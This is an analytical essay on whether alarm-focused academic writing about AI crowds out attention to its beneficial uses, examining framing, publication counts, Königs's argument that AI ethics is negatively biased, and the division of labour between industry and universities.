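# Does alarm about AI in academic writing crowd out attention to its empowering uses?

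## The claim and what would show it to be true

Academics in almost every discipline now write about artificial intelligence (AI), and a good deal of this writing is about harm, from biased hiring software to human extinction. Several scholars object to the balance. The mild form of their objection is that academics describe the dangers of AI at length and say little about what people could do with it. A stronger form adds the causal claim that attention to the dangers crowds out beneficial uses, meaning that it displaces research, public interest and policy that would otherwise go to them.

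Schneier and Sanders (2025), a security technologist and a data scientist, express this worry in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*. They accept most of the criticisms of AI, including deepfakes, the exploitation of data labellers and enormous energy use. They report strong negative sentiment in every research community they have worked with, from cybersecurity to drug discovery, and cite surveys in which scientists at large are more pessimistic than AI specialists. They worry that people who could steer the technology may come to see it as "a lost cause and sit out that process". Many in climate politics have argued that action needs a clear path towards a good outcome, and Schneier and Sanders apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that scientists should publicise what already works, such as translation for marginalised sign languages and indigenous African languages, or software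 that helps policymakers take in the views of many constituents.

In their essay, Schneier and Sanders set scientists four tasks: documenting harmful applications of AI, reforming the industry, putting AI to good use and preparing institutions for its effects. They do not ask academics to write less about harm. They fear that scientists will withdraw, but they name no one who already has. Their fear starts from the mood of scientists, which may come as much from the news as from journals.

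The literary scholar Underwood (2025), in *A more interesting upside of AI*, sees a "surprising void" where a positive vision of AI should be. Underwood compares AI with aeroplanes, which also did great damage, but whose benefit, the freedom of flight, people could always see. Underwood puts much of the blame for the void on AI enthusiasts, who advertise a superintelligence that takes over from human agency. It is unclear what people would get to do in such a world. If that diagnosis is right, the positive vision would still be missing even if every critic of AI stopped writing.

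The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives five reasons against treating the ethics of AI entirely as a matter of risk. One is that some of the harms have already happened, and another is that the discussion "should not be framed only in negative terms" and ought to produce a vision of a future worth wanting. The entry also explains why the field is so negative: the "ethics of" anything deals with the ethical problems of that thing and leaves its merits to others. On that account, the negativity reflects a division of labour rather than hostility to AI. The philosopher Peter Königs is more critical, and argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (2025) that institutional pressures bias the field's picture of AI.

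### Framing, and the trouble with "alarmist"

All of these writers are complaining about framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition in communication research. A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable), which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do.

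Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the text said that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When it described the same programmes by deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22% chose the first. Both versions were accurate. A frame can therefore change people's choices without exaggeration, because stressing one aspect draws attention away from the rest.

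"Alarmist" is a poor word to start with because it implies that the danger is overstated. Anyone who sorts papers into an alarmist pile and an empowering pile has assumed that the first pile exaggerates. To show that it does, someone has to compare the papers' claims with what happened, or with better data. The neutral term is risk-focused writing, which means writing mainly about the harms or dangers of AI, whether or not it exaggerates them. "Alarmist framing" is then the accusation that a piece of risk-focused writing exaggerates.

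Negativity bias is easy to confuse with one-sidedness, which is a milder charge. Negativity bias is a systematic tendency to overstate harms or to report harms that do not exist. One-sidedness means leaving out the positive side, even if every negative statement is true. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is openly one-sided. (A scoping review systematically searches and codes a literature to map which topics it covers.) The reviewers explain that they deliberately tilted their search towards the upper bound of potential harm, and they tell readers not to treat the result as a cost-benefit analysis. They also call the research on AI young, with many single-session studies and theoretical papers. None of this is exaggeration, but it would be an exaggeration to cite the review as proof that digital technology does more harm than good.

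A use of AI is empowering if it expands what people can do, know or decide, rather than only making a profit for the seller. This definition includes sign-language translation but excludes an advertising system that only raises sales.

### Which literature?

"Academic writing about AI" covers fields with different habits and, often, different people. AI ethics, largely part of philosophy and social science, studies the moral questions that AI raises. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Part of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found terms for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks only in safety papers, while bias, fairness, labour conditions and the environment featured far more in ethics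 papers.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 conference papers down to 6,442 on ethics or safety, mapped their co-authorships, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. A critic who has extinction scenarios in mind and one who is tired of papers on algorithmic bias are therefore complaining about two largely separate groups.

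Even within one field, labelling a paper as safety research does not settle whether it is risk-focused. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. More than a third of the safety abstracts described no harm of any kind. An interpretability paper may be motivated by fear of disaster but contain only engineering, and how a coder classifies such papers could substantially change the total for the whole field.

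Ethics and safety are both far smaller than the rest of machine learning, and together they made up 9.2% of the papers in Silva's collection. Counting the rest of machine learning makes risk-focused writing a small minority, while excluding it almost guarantees a negative lean. Most technical papers do not openly discuss benefit or harm to people, so finding a lean in them takes a different method. For the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), researchers annotated 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, recording how far each one cited a technical or social need as its justification and how far it discussed possible negative impacts.

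The pattern is different in applied research. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies. Of those on the environment, 82% portrayed AI's effects as positive. Those on human well-being split almost evenly, 44% positive and 46% negative, but the balance varied by topic. Of the studies on health, 51% were positive, while 65% of those on existential risk were negative. Some of this is selection, because engineers who write about AI and the environment often test applications designed to improve environmental performance. Researchers who test a diagnostic tool or a tutoring program are in a similar position, so positive results are probably more common in medicine and education than in philosophy, whatever AI's actual effects.

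### Three links

The strong claim is a chain, and it helps to take it apart:

1. **Lean.** The literature leans negative.
2. **Uptake.** Readers, researchers or officials absorb the lean.
3. **Displacement.** Beneficial uses then get less attention than they otherwise would.

Each link in the chain can fail on its own. The papers might lean negative but have few readers outside the field. Entman gave a similar warning that a frame found in a text may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. Officials might also absorb every warning and respond by paying for safer versions of useful tools, in which case the warnings would not have displaced attention to beneficial uses. Those uses can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to academics, such as a lack of profit. Proponents fear that the chain ends in underuse, the failure to use a technology where it would do good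 because of fear, ignorance or excessive caution, but underuse alone would not prove that the chain caused it.

Exaggeration is not one of the links. Accurate warnings could crowd out work on benefits, and wild ones could leave it untouched.

Most of the dispute over displacement is about whether concern about harm and interest in benefits are substitutes, where more of one means less of the other, or complements, which rise together. The case for substitutes is that attention is scarce. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), Zhu treated the public agenda as zero-sum because it can carry only so many issues at once. But when Zhu tested a mathematical model of this on three issues of the day, the results included one-way attraction between issues as well as mutual competition. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023) used data from the United States, Italy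 and China during the coronavirus pandemic. It found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. Two concerns can therefore be substitutes by one measure and not by another, and "attention" in the claim about AI could mean press coverage, grant money or what people care about.

Within AI, attention to risks and attention to empowering uses can complement each other. For example, a researcher who shows that a diagnostic tool fails on some patients has written a risk paper, and may also have made the tool fit for use.

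Critics of AI use the same scarcity argument against one another. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that concern with existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from harms people suffer now. Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. These claims differ from the one about beneficial uses only in what is supposedly neglected, and they need the same proof.

### Counts, shares and the missing comparison

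A hypothetical field publishes 60 papers on AI's risks and 40 on its benefits in one year, then 150 on risks and 50 on benefits some years later. The benefit share has fallen from 40% to 25%, while the number of benefit papers has risen by a quarter. Neither figure can settle whether risk papers crowded out benefit papers, though proponents of the claim will cite the share and opponents the count. Answering that requires a comparison with a counterfactual in which risk writing did not grow, and the published record is compatible with several versions of that counterfactual.

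| Benefit papers if risk papers had stayed at 60 | Benefit papers in fact | Effect of the growth in risk papers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 20 crowded out |
| 50 | 50 | none |
| 40 | 50 | 10 brought in |

The old share is a poor benchmark for a fast-growing field. By that benchmark, 80 of the 200 papers (40 per cent) should have been about benefits, 30 more than there were. But this assumes that authors would have written 200 papers anyway, just on different subjects. That assumption suits a journal with a fixed number of pages. In a fast-growing field, many of the people who write about risk may have come to AI because of the risks.

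In a real case from Silva's data, ethics papers at the ten conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, Silva reports shares. Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, and ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics, but ethics lost neither papers nor share across the ten venues. At the machine-learning and language-processing conferences alone, its share fell to 4.2%. Counts cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster without the boom in safety.

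### What each kind of evidence can show

Reviews that code the content of papers, such as Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 review on generative AI, are the natural way to check whether the literature leans toward alarm. They don't show whether the alarm is exaggerated, because they record what authors concluded, not whether the authors were right. Tallies can also mislead about what readers take away. Entman complained that coders often add up positive and negative messages as if each carried the same weight with readers.

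Survey experiments can test uptake itself by giving random groups of respondents different texts and comparing their answers. They can isolate a text's effect on its readers, but reading one short text in an experiment is very different from years of reading in a profession. Ordinary opinion surveys cover more people but provide less evidence about causes, because a worried respondent may never have read an academic paper.

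Displacement is the hardest link to test. Publication counts and funding figures show where effort went, but not where it would have gone without the alarm. An outside shock can help researchers estimate that, as the pandemic did for climate change, because the climate debate did not cause the pandemic. AI has no clean equivalent, since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 raised interest in both harms and benefits. Researchers can use case studies to examine whether warnings stopped a single application, delayed it or got it repaired, which may reveal a mechanism but not how common it is. The policy record shows what governments funded and restricted and the reasons they gave. Those reasons should be treated with some suspicion, since a minister who cites a paper on bias to justify a restriction may have wanted it anyway.

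## The argument that academic incentives favour bad news

In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Peter Königs, a philosopher at TU Dortmund University who has published in AI ethics, accepts that AI raises serious moral problems. But he asks why the field's journals portray such a promising technology so bleakly. He argues that working conditions in the field push its members towards bad news, largely regardless of how good or bad AI turns out to be.

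Königs finds a long list of problems in those journals, including responsibility gaps (cases where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed), moral deskilling (people losing their skill at moral judgement because machines do it for them), privacy, manipulation and job loss. The articles tend to mention benefits only briefly before turning to a problem. He can name defenders of AI, such as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the investor Marc Andreessen, but none of those he lists is an academic philosopher. This is one reader's impression of the tone, but he also offers an explanation for it.

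### Why an ethicist looks for problems

Most branches of philosophy have standing questions, such as what justice is in political philosophy or what knowledge is in epistemology, and papers defend or attack answers to them. AI ethicists, by contrast, usually write in response to a new system that a company has released or is expected to release. Königs made the point more bluntly in an earlier conference talk, whose abstract appears in PT-AI's *Presentations C Abstracts*. He argued that technologies are attempts to solve problems, so ethicists who want to comment on them "are practically forced to find fault with these solutions".

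Königs believes that an unwritten rule also keeps out papers that only report a good effect. He asks readers to imagine an article arguing that ChatGPT is good for educational justice because it gives everyone cheap learning resources, or that self-driving cars are good for social justice because the poorest gain most from cheaper transport. Both claims may be true and important, yet either article would look odd in an ethics journal. Papers that only report a harm are routine. Königs cites a recent one that opens by noting how many harms of AI the literature has already found, and then announces one that the literature has missed.

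Good effects can appear as part of a larger argument, such as one against a ban or for a subsidy. Königs thinks the rule is sensible, because news of a good effect gives readers a reason to be pleased, while news of a bad one gives them a reason to act. But he concedes that the rule is a conjecture, based on how strange the imagined papers look and on the fact that the rule would make sense. He has no rejected manuscripts as evidence.

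Finally, like other academics, ethicists have to publish to keep their posts, and they often need grants to win promotion. According to the talk's abstract, a funding proposal that does not portray AI as ethically problematic in some way "has little chance of approval".

On this account, the pessimism depends on all three features. If AI ethicists had lasting questions of their own, they could work on those instead of the latest product. If journals accepted papers in praise of AI, optimists would write some. And if nobody had to publish, an ethicist with no criticism to make could write nothing. The philosopher Michael Huemer has accused ethicists in general of inflating moral problems. Königs replies that this may be true, but an ethicist in another branch who has no criticism to make can still write about whether morality is objective.

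Königs admits that ethicists also propose remedies for the problems they raise and write response pieces arguing that a supposed problem is minor or unreal, and that some work on questions that are not mainly worries, such as whether an AI system could be a friend. He gives these exceptions little weight, because a remedy presupposes a problem and response pieces usually attract less notice than the alarms they answer. He has no citation counts for the second claim, though they could be collected. Deflating non-issues does have some standing in the field, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI ethics includes it among its aims. But Waelen (2026), in *Existentialists wanted*, complains that the wider research community seems to treat philosophical work on AI as relevant only when it ultimately serves ethical and societal goals. If so, philosophers are under pressure to present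 even topics that are not mainly worries as problems.

### From gloom to bias

The argument so far explains why the field's tone is gloomy, but that tone might be accurate. Königs argues that it is misleading because the field's picture of AI is one-sided and negatively biased.

Königs explains one-sidedness by imagining a traveller back from England who talks only about the bad weather, the price of London hotels, the decay of the old industrial towns and the state of the railways. Every remark is true, but listeners get the wrong idea of the country. Königs thinks AI ethics gives a similarly one-sided picture of AI, though a less extreme one.

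The example works only if the listener expects a full account of England. A listener who had asked what could go wrong on the trip would have no complaint. How misleading AI ethics is therefore depends on what its readers expect from it. A reader who knows that ethicists specialise in problems can allow for that, but a minister or journalist who takes the field's output as an overall verdict on AI is misled in the same way as the traveller's listener.

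The charge of bias goes further, and Königs gives three reasons to expect ethicists to inflate problems or see ones that are not there:

- **Habit.** Critique is the ethicist's main tool, and a person with only a hammer sees nails everywhere. Someone who approaches each new system by asking what might be worrying about it will sometimes see a worry that is not there. This would happen even without career pressure.
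- **Reward.** People with an incentive to defend a position tend to defend it more often than the evidence warrants. Königs adds the case of large research projects that take on an ethicist to advise the engineers. The ethicist can hardly report that the work is wonderful and raises no issues, since finding issues is the job.
- **Selection.** Optimists may avoid a field that obliges them to dwell on drawbacks, while sceptics find it attractive. The field then lacks the people who might have corrected the other two tendencies.

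The argument from reward needs the extra premise that there are too many ethicists for the problems available. An incentive to publish problems is also an incentive to find real ones. If AI produces real moral problems faster than ethicists can write them up, ethicists can satisfy editors and grant committees without exaggerating. The pressure to exaggerate becomes serious only when real problems are scarce. Königs comes close to saying this at the end of his paper, where he suggests that the field may have outgrown its supply of problems, but he does not estimate the number of ethicists or the number of problems.

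*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* offers a psychological reason for distrust instead. It cites experiments in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave professional philosophers, other academics and lay people familiar moral puzzles in different orders. The order changed the answers of all three groups, including those of philosophers with doctorates in ethics. This is direct evidence that ethical training does not make judgement steady, but it doesn't show a negative lean, because an order effect can push a judgement either way.

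### Two disputed examples

Königs illustrates each form of exaggeration with one example, and warns that both are controversial.

Königs's example of an inflated problem is the opacity of medical algorithms. Deep-learning systems are often "black boxes", meaning that even experts who can see the inputs and outputs cannot follow the reasoning in between. Many ethicists treat this as a major obstacle to using them in medicine, and there is a large literature on how to make them explainable or make up for the lack of explanations. Königs sides with a minority who think the most important thing is whether the diagnosis or treatment works. Human doctors often cannot explain their judgements either, and few people find that troubling. He limits the claim to medicine and grants that opacity may be a real problem there, though a smaller one than the volume of writing suggests.

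Königs uses responsibility gaps as his example of a problem that may not exist at all. In the standard case, an autonomous weapon kills civilians, and supposedly neither the machine nor anyone else is to blame. Königs finds it hard to believe that a commander escapes blame because the drone was autonomous. Commanders have always used weapons that behave unpredictably, and they answer for the risks they take. He thinks most papers assume that the gaps exist and go straight to ways of closing them.

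Königs had already written about these gaps in 2022, and the philosopher Marc Champagne answered him in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. On Champagne's reading, Königs accepted that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denied that the gaps need trouble anyone. Champagne thinks this position fails because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is by definition something to be concerned about. His reply has less force against the newer suggestion that the gaps may not exist. Still, the example is one side of an ongoing dispute, and a reader who agrees with Champagne will see no exaggeration here.

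In the talk, Königs used an example that is easier to check than the meaning of "responsibility", because data can bear on it. "Surveillance capitalism" is a hostile name for the business of making money from user data, and some writers have described it as a mortal threat to democracy. Königs cited empirical studies suggesting that fears about filter bubbles, echo chambers and misinformation spread by algorithms are exaggerated. But he also says that the alarm runs through popular discourse as well as much of the philosophical debate. People outside universities do not need to publish in ethics journals, so academic incentives cannot explain all of it.

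### The comparison with the replication crisis

Königs models this argument on the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many published experiments in psychology, medicine and other fields and failed to get the same results. The usual explanation is that scientists' careers depend on publication, and leading journals prefer striking new findings to repetitions of old studies or to null results, which report that an effect did not show up. As a result, the journals publish many findings of effects that do not exist.

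Königs sees in AI ethics the same career pressure and preference for one kind of paper that contributed to the replication crisis, except that the unwelcome papers are those with good news rather than null results. The philosopher Wesley Buckwalter has similarly argued that philosophy as a whole shares many of the conditions behind the crisis. Königs's claim is narrower because it rests on conditions he thinks are peculiar to AI ethics, or at most to the ethics of technology.

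He also says the comparison with psychology is imperfect. Some of the bad results in psychology came from misconduct, such as "p-hacking", where a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant, and he does not accuse any AI ethicist of anything similar.

The more important difference is that critics of psychology could rerun experiments and show that results did not replicate, whereas Königs can only point to bad incentives. He acknowledges that his case is indirect, and he is unsure whether similar direct evidence could exist in ethics, where any attempt to debunk a moral claim will itself be controversial.

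This is too pessimistic about part of the field. Nobody can replicate a claim about what justice requires, but many papers in AI ethics contain factual premises, such as that a system treats one group worse, that users cannot detect manipulation, or that people lose a skill once a machine takes it over. Researchers could list such premises from ten-year-old papers and check how many proved true. They could also test the unwritten rule by sending reviewers pairs of abstracts that differ only in whether the moral effect is good or bad. Either study could contradict Königs's suspicion as easily as confirm it.

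### Could the bias be useful?

Königs answers two objections, both of which grant that individual ethicists lean negative. One is that this lean may not harm the field as a whole. In *The Fable of the Bees*, the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville claimed that private vices can bring public benefits, and some philosophers of science think the same of intellectual vices. Their strongest example is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Scientists with this bias work hard to support their own hypotheses and answer objections, so the community explores each idea thoroughly before giving it up. Because different scientists favour different ideas, their errors can cancel out.

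Königs replies that negativity bias pushes everyone who has it in the same direction, so their biases do not cancel out. His argument does not require every AI ethicist to have the bias. The group also cannot correct the selection effect, because it results from who is in the field rather than from individual failings.

The reply works better for the overall verdict on AI than for particular claims, because critics of AI compete with one another. Someone who thinks algorithmic bias is the urgent problem has good reason to look for flaws in a paper about extinction, and some ethicists do dismiss extinction scenarios as a distraction. Researchers in such a field may not question their shared belief that AI is troubling, but they still challenge each other's claims about specific harms.

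The other objection is that the whole field is biased but that this bias is welcome, because the technology industry oversells AI and society needs a group that overstates the dangers so that the two errors average out. The premise about industry is plausible, and Königs largely grants it. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners from various roles and industries described workplaces that value speed, scale and measurable performance over sustained ethical reflection.

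Königs replies that anyone would be uneasy about an ethics institute that advertised a policy of exaggerating AI's problems. He adds that true answers to philosophical questions may be valuable for their own sake, though he notes that pragmatists would disagree. His main reply is that the objection leaves out most of society. Some officials are eager to regulate, and professional associations have an interest in blocking machines that replace their members. The public tends to underrate the economic benefits of labour-saving technology, and people generally fear a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. It is unclear whether society would be too keen on AI or too wary of it if ethicists kept quiet, so nobody can say which way a deliberate bias should point. Königs would prefer ethicists to act as neutral referees whom both sides can trust.

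The averaging is also doubtful because two exaggerations cancel only for someone who hears both and gives them similar weight. An investor who reads company announcements and a hospital ethics committee that reads the journals would each hear only one. These objections don't apply to the argument that ethicists should concentrate on risks while describing them accurately. Königs explicitly accepts rigorous scrutiny of AI and objects only to overstating the findings.

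### What a reader should conclude

Königs concludes that the bias supplies an undercutting defeater for the field's negative verdict. In epistemology, a defeater is a reason to give up a belief or hold it less firmly. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, whereas an undercutting defeater undermines only the link between the belief and its evidence. In the textbook example, a wall looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the reason to think it is red, but gives no reason to think it is some other colour.

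He borrows a second example from the philosopher David Christensen. A hospital doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes drugs, and a nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. Although the nurse has said nothing about the patient, the doctor should be less confident, at least until going over the case again.

Suppose a reader thinks a new AI system has a 50% chance of being seriously harmful, then reads an ethics paper condemning it. Suppose also that ethicists condemn 90% of seriously harmful systems. How much the paper should change the reader's estimate depends on how often ethicists condemn systems that are not seriously harmful.

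| Share of other systems that ethicists condemn | Probability of serious harm after reading the paper |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% |
| 80% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = about 53% |

In the second case the condemnation is almost worthless as evidence, since it would probably have come anyway. But the probability has not fallen below the 50% that the reader started with, so Königs can say that his argument weakens the case against AI without making a case for it. How much it weakens that case depends on the figure in the left-hand column, for which he has no estimate. The bias matters little if the true figure is near 30%, but if it is near 80%, the field's overall verdict should count for very little.

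He accepts that AI may still turn out to be bad on balance, and that no particular worry is false merely because the field overproduces worries. Each one deserves an answer on its merits, and he thinks that even a small chance of a catastrophically destructive superintelligence is important. The talk's abstract went further, concluding that AI probably needs less regulation than the mood of the field suggests and that legislators should proceed with caution. A reason to discount the ethicists' verdict does not easily support either conclusion on its own, because a legislator would still need other evidence about whether a given rule is a good idea.

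The defeater also weakens the field's testimony more than its arguments. Someone who has only heard that ethicists are worried should give that worry less weight, but someone who has read a paper and checked its premises has less reason to do so, like the doctor who has slept and gone over the case again.

### The reforms

The abstract of *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* ends with a call to "explore ways of reforming the system", but the paper offers no cure. Experimental scientists could respond to the replication crisis by registering their studies in advance, publishing null results and sharing their data. Königs sees no equivalent for AI ethics, because each of the three features makes sense on its own. The field will go on commenting on new technology, and journals have a fair reason to reject papers that merely praise it. Any new system of academic rewards might have worse side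 effects than the old one, and rewarding response pieces could bring a flood of trivial quibbles.

He therefore proposes changes of habit instead. Authors should know about the pressure and resist it, and reviewers and editors should examine claims of ethical problems more strictly. Ethicists should bring more outsiders, especially AI developers and computer scientists, into their research to check its conclusions. Developers know whether a system works as an ethicist describes it, but they also have a stake in the answer, so they are better placed to correct the facts than to judge how much the harm matters.

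Königs's "nuclear option" is to shrink the field. He notes that other writers have called it overgrown, and he asks whether its funding would do more good elsewhere. Fewer ethicists per problem would also mean less need to invent problems. But if AI keeps creating serious new problems, a smaller field would leave real ones unexamined.

### How much of the field the argument fits

Königs writes about philosophers, but "AI ethics" covers several kinds of work. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes them by how they connect "AI" and "ethics".

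In what Ratti calls *ethics and AI*, researchers compare a system's tasks and goals with moral commitments that people already have, such as fairness or privacy, and point out any conflicts. This requires little technical knowledge. Königs's description fits this work best, since what it usually yields is a tension between a technology and a value.

*Ethics in AI* tries to build the values into the system, for instance by choosing a measure of fairness and changing the data or the model to meet it. Many of the people who do this are computer scientists, and Königs would class their work as remedies that presuppose a problem. Some of it does, but so does a paper on better brakes, and nobody reads that as an attack on cars. Ratti's main example is a 2024 paper by London and Heidari, who want designers to treat AI systems as assistive technologies. They draw on the capability approach, a theory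 associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum that judges social arrangements by what people are actually free to do and be. London and Heidari criticise existing methods of aligning AI with human values, but they aim to make AI useful to people, so their paper is hard to describe as panic.

Ratti uses *ethics of AI* to mean the study of how a system and its surroundings shape each other. His example is a widely used algorithm for predicting health risks. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, because it used spending on health care as a sign of illness and so overlooked people with poor access to care. Whatever pressures those researchers were under, others could examine their data, so a general suspicion of ethicists does little to weaken the result. Ratti's account of the ethicist's work still gives Königs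 some support. Ratti defines the goal here as analysing how a system "might negatively shape communal practices", although his method could equally well find improvements.

Computer science papers have sometimes favoured good news instead. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad outcomes. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that authors tended to say more about the good outcomes, and that some omitted the bad ones altogether. It suggests several possible causes, including industry incentives, which may influence the many academics who collaborate with companies, and confusion with other "broader impact" requirements. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) likewise says that AI research papers discuss positive impacts more routinely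 than negative ones.

These findings are several years old, and they fit rather well with Königs's general idea that researchers stress whatever their profession rewards. People who build systems have reason to advertise the benefits, while those who comment on them have reason to find faults. But his mechanism then predicts pessimism only in the commentary, and optimism in the much larger technical literature.

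The argument also does not show that alarm crowds out attention to AI's beneficial uses. It explains why ethicists do not write papers in praise of AI, but not whether anyone else writes fewer of them. A doctor or an engineer with a good result can publish it in a medical or engineering journal. Lifting the pressure would not necessarily turn ethicists towards beneficial uses either. By Königs's reasoning, some would take up the long-standing questions of moral philosophy and others would publish less. He comes closest to a claim of displacement when he questions the cost of the field, since the money could be spent on something else, but he does not say what.

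### Pressure from industry

Philosophers of AI also have growing reasons to please the industry. In July 2026, O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* explained their open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose relevant industry ties and conflicts of interest. The letter describes ties between philosophers and companies producing AI products as "now especially common". In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor describes "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" over the past five years. That summer, Philosophy Now's *News* (2026) announced a "jobs bonanza" as AI companies recruited philosophers. A philosopher hoping for one of those jobs may hesitate to write the kind of paper that Königs says the journals want.

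*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay responding to the letter, supports disclosure but argues that the worry is lopsided. Its author, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, endorses Königs's account of the field and adds some more personal motives. Chatbots have forced academics to redesign their courses, have swamped editors with bad submissions and may lower the status of people who make a living from their expertise. The essay also argues that funders outside industry have agendas, citing the Mellon Foundation's decision in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. Compared with these influences, the author argues, a few enthusiasts with company money "hardly skew the literature". The essay discloses its own grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

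The essay counts neither the enthusiasts nor the critics, so its comparison of the two pressures is a judgement, like Königs's. In a comment below the essay, a journal editor describes nearly a dozen submissions that read as if an AI had written them. The largest group argued that relying on AI causes one problem or another for knowledge. If the editor has identified them correctly, the critical paper is now so standard that chatbots, or the people prompting them, produce it by default. This is limited evidence, however, because it rests on a few papers and one editor's impression of them.

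Other critics think the field is already too obliging. *Empirical AI Ethics Reconfiguring Ethics towards a Situated, Plural, and Transformative Approach* (2025) reports the charge that AI ethics often serves companies through "ethics washing", working more as public relations than as a way to prevent harm. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, wants an ethics that is "relevant and political" and leaves the ivory tower. These critics and Königs could both be right. Ethicists might publish a great many worries while companies use them to reassure the public and change very little. In that case, the pessimism in journals would not threaten beneficial products.

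Some people inside the profession resist the gloom too. In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), the interim director of its Institute for Ethics in AI attacks ethics washing and then warns against "us-washing", the habit of casting AI as the villain and humanity as blameless.

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* points out that AI companies also fund research on existential risk from AI, perhaps because such research makes their products look world-historically powerful. If so, companies have a commercial reason to fund some of the most frightening papers in the literature. If papers disclosed their funding, readers could at least compare company-funded papers with the rest and see whether company funding goes with good news or bad.

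## Arguments for and against a literature that concentrates on risk

If academic writing about AI does lean towards risk, the lean could be harmless, just as a toxicology journal's focus on poisons is not a bias against chemistry. It could even be the best use of academics' time. Both possibilities depend on what happens to beneficial uses when academics do not write about them, and on whether the warnings themselves do damage.

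### Leaving the benefits to industry

The main argument for concentrating on risk is that it divides labour between companies and universities. A company that builds a useful AI product can sell it, so it has a strong reason to look for useful applications and advertise them. It has much less reason to study harms to third parties, meaning people who neither buy the product nor own the company. For example, a landlord who buys tenant-screening software will complain to the seller if it is slow, but a family it wrongly rejects isn't a customer and may never learn that software was involved. Economists call such harms externalities, and someone outside the market usually has to look for them. University researchers are obvious candidates. On this view, they should concentrate on risk even if AI does far more good than harm, because others will find the good. This argument doesn't require academics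 to exaggerate dangers, unlike the argument that they should do so to offset industry optimism.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay on what AI could do for health, poverty and government. He opens by explaining why he had previously talked mostly about risk. His first reason is that people's actions can greatly change the likelihood of the risks, whereas market forces drive the technology and many of its benefits, which he thinks will arrive almost regardless. He also did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company or a prophet leading people to salvation. Finally, he thought that the "sci-fi" tone of much talk about radical AI futures, such as uploaded minds and space exploration, made listeners take the benefits less seriously.

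Only the argument from leverage applies easily to academics. The other reasons are mostly about how the head of an AI company sounds. The worry about propaganda is actually a reason for professors with no stake in the industry to write about benefits, since they can report that a tutoring program works and be believed more readily than the company that sells it. Companies' claims about benefits need outside testing just as their claims about safety do, so the division of labour already gives academics some work on benefits.

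The argument from leverage also has an exception, because markets supply what people can pay for. Amodei concedes that "many (not all)" of the benefits seem inevitable. He puts annual output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He hopes for economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries, but calls this a dream scenario that will not happen by default.

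Markets also neglect some benefits, which weakens the case for concentrating on harm. A company that makes a translation tool for a sign language with few users cannot collect much of the value it creates, just as the seller of tenant-screening software does not pay for the harm it causes. The economic argument therefore supports research on whatever markets neglect, whether harms or benefits.

Defenders of the division of labour can reply that markets reach more people than critics expect. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without philanthropy. General-purpose chatbots could spread the same way, since software is cheap to copy. But a tool for diagnosing a disease found mainly in poor countries needs local data, trials and a health service able to use it, and somebody has to pay for those before the tool can be copied cheaply. The phone example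 is therefore better evidence about chatbots than about specialised tools.

### What one more paper adds

In the argument from leverage, the expected gain from a paper is the value of an outcome multiplied by how much the paper raises the outcome's probability. When a paper is about a harm, the outcome is that somebody averts the harm.

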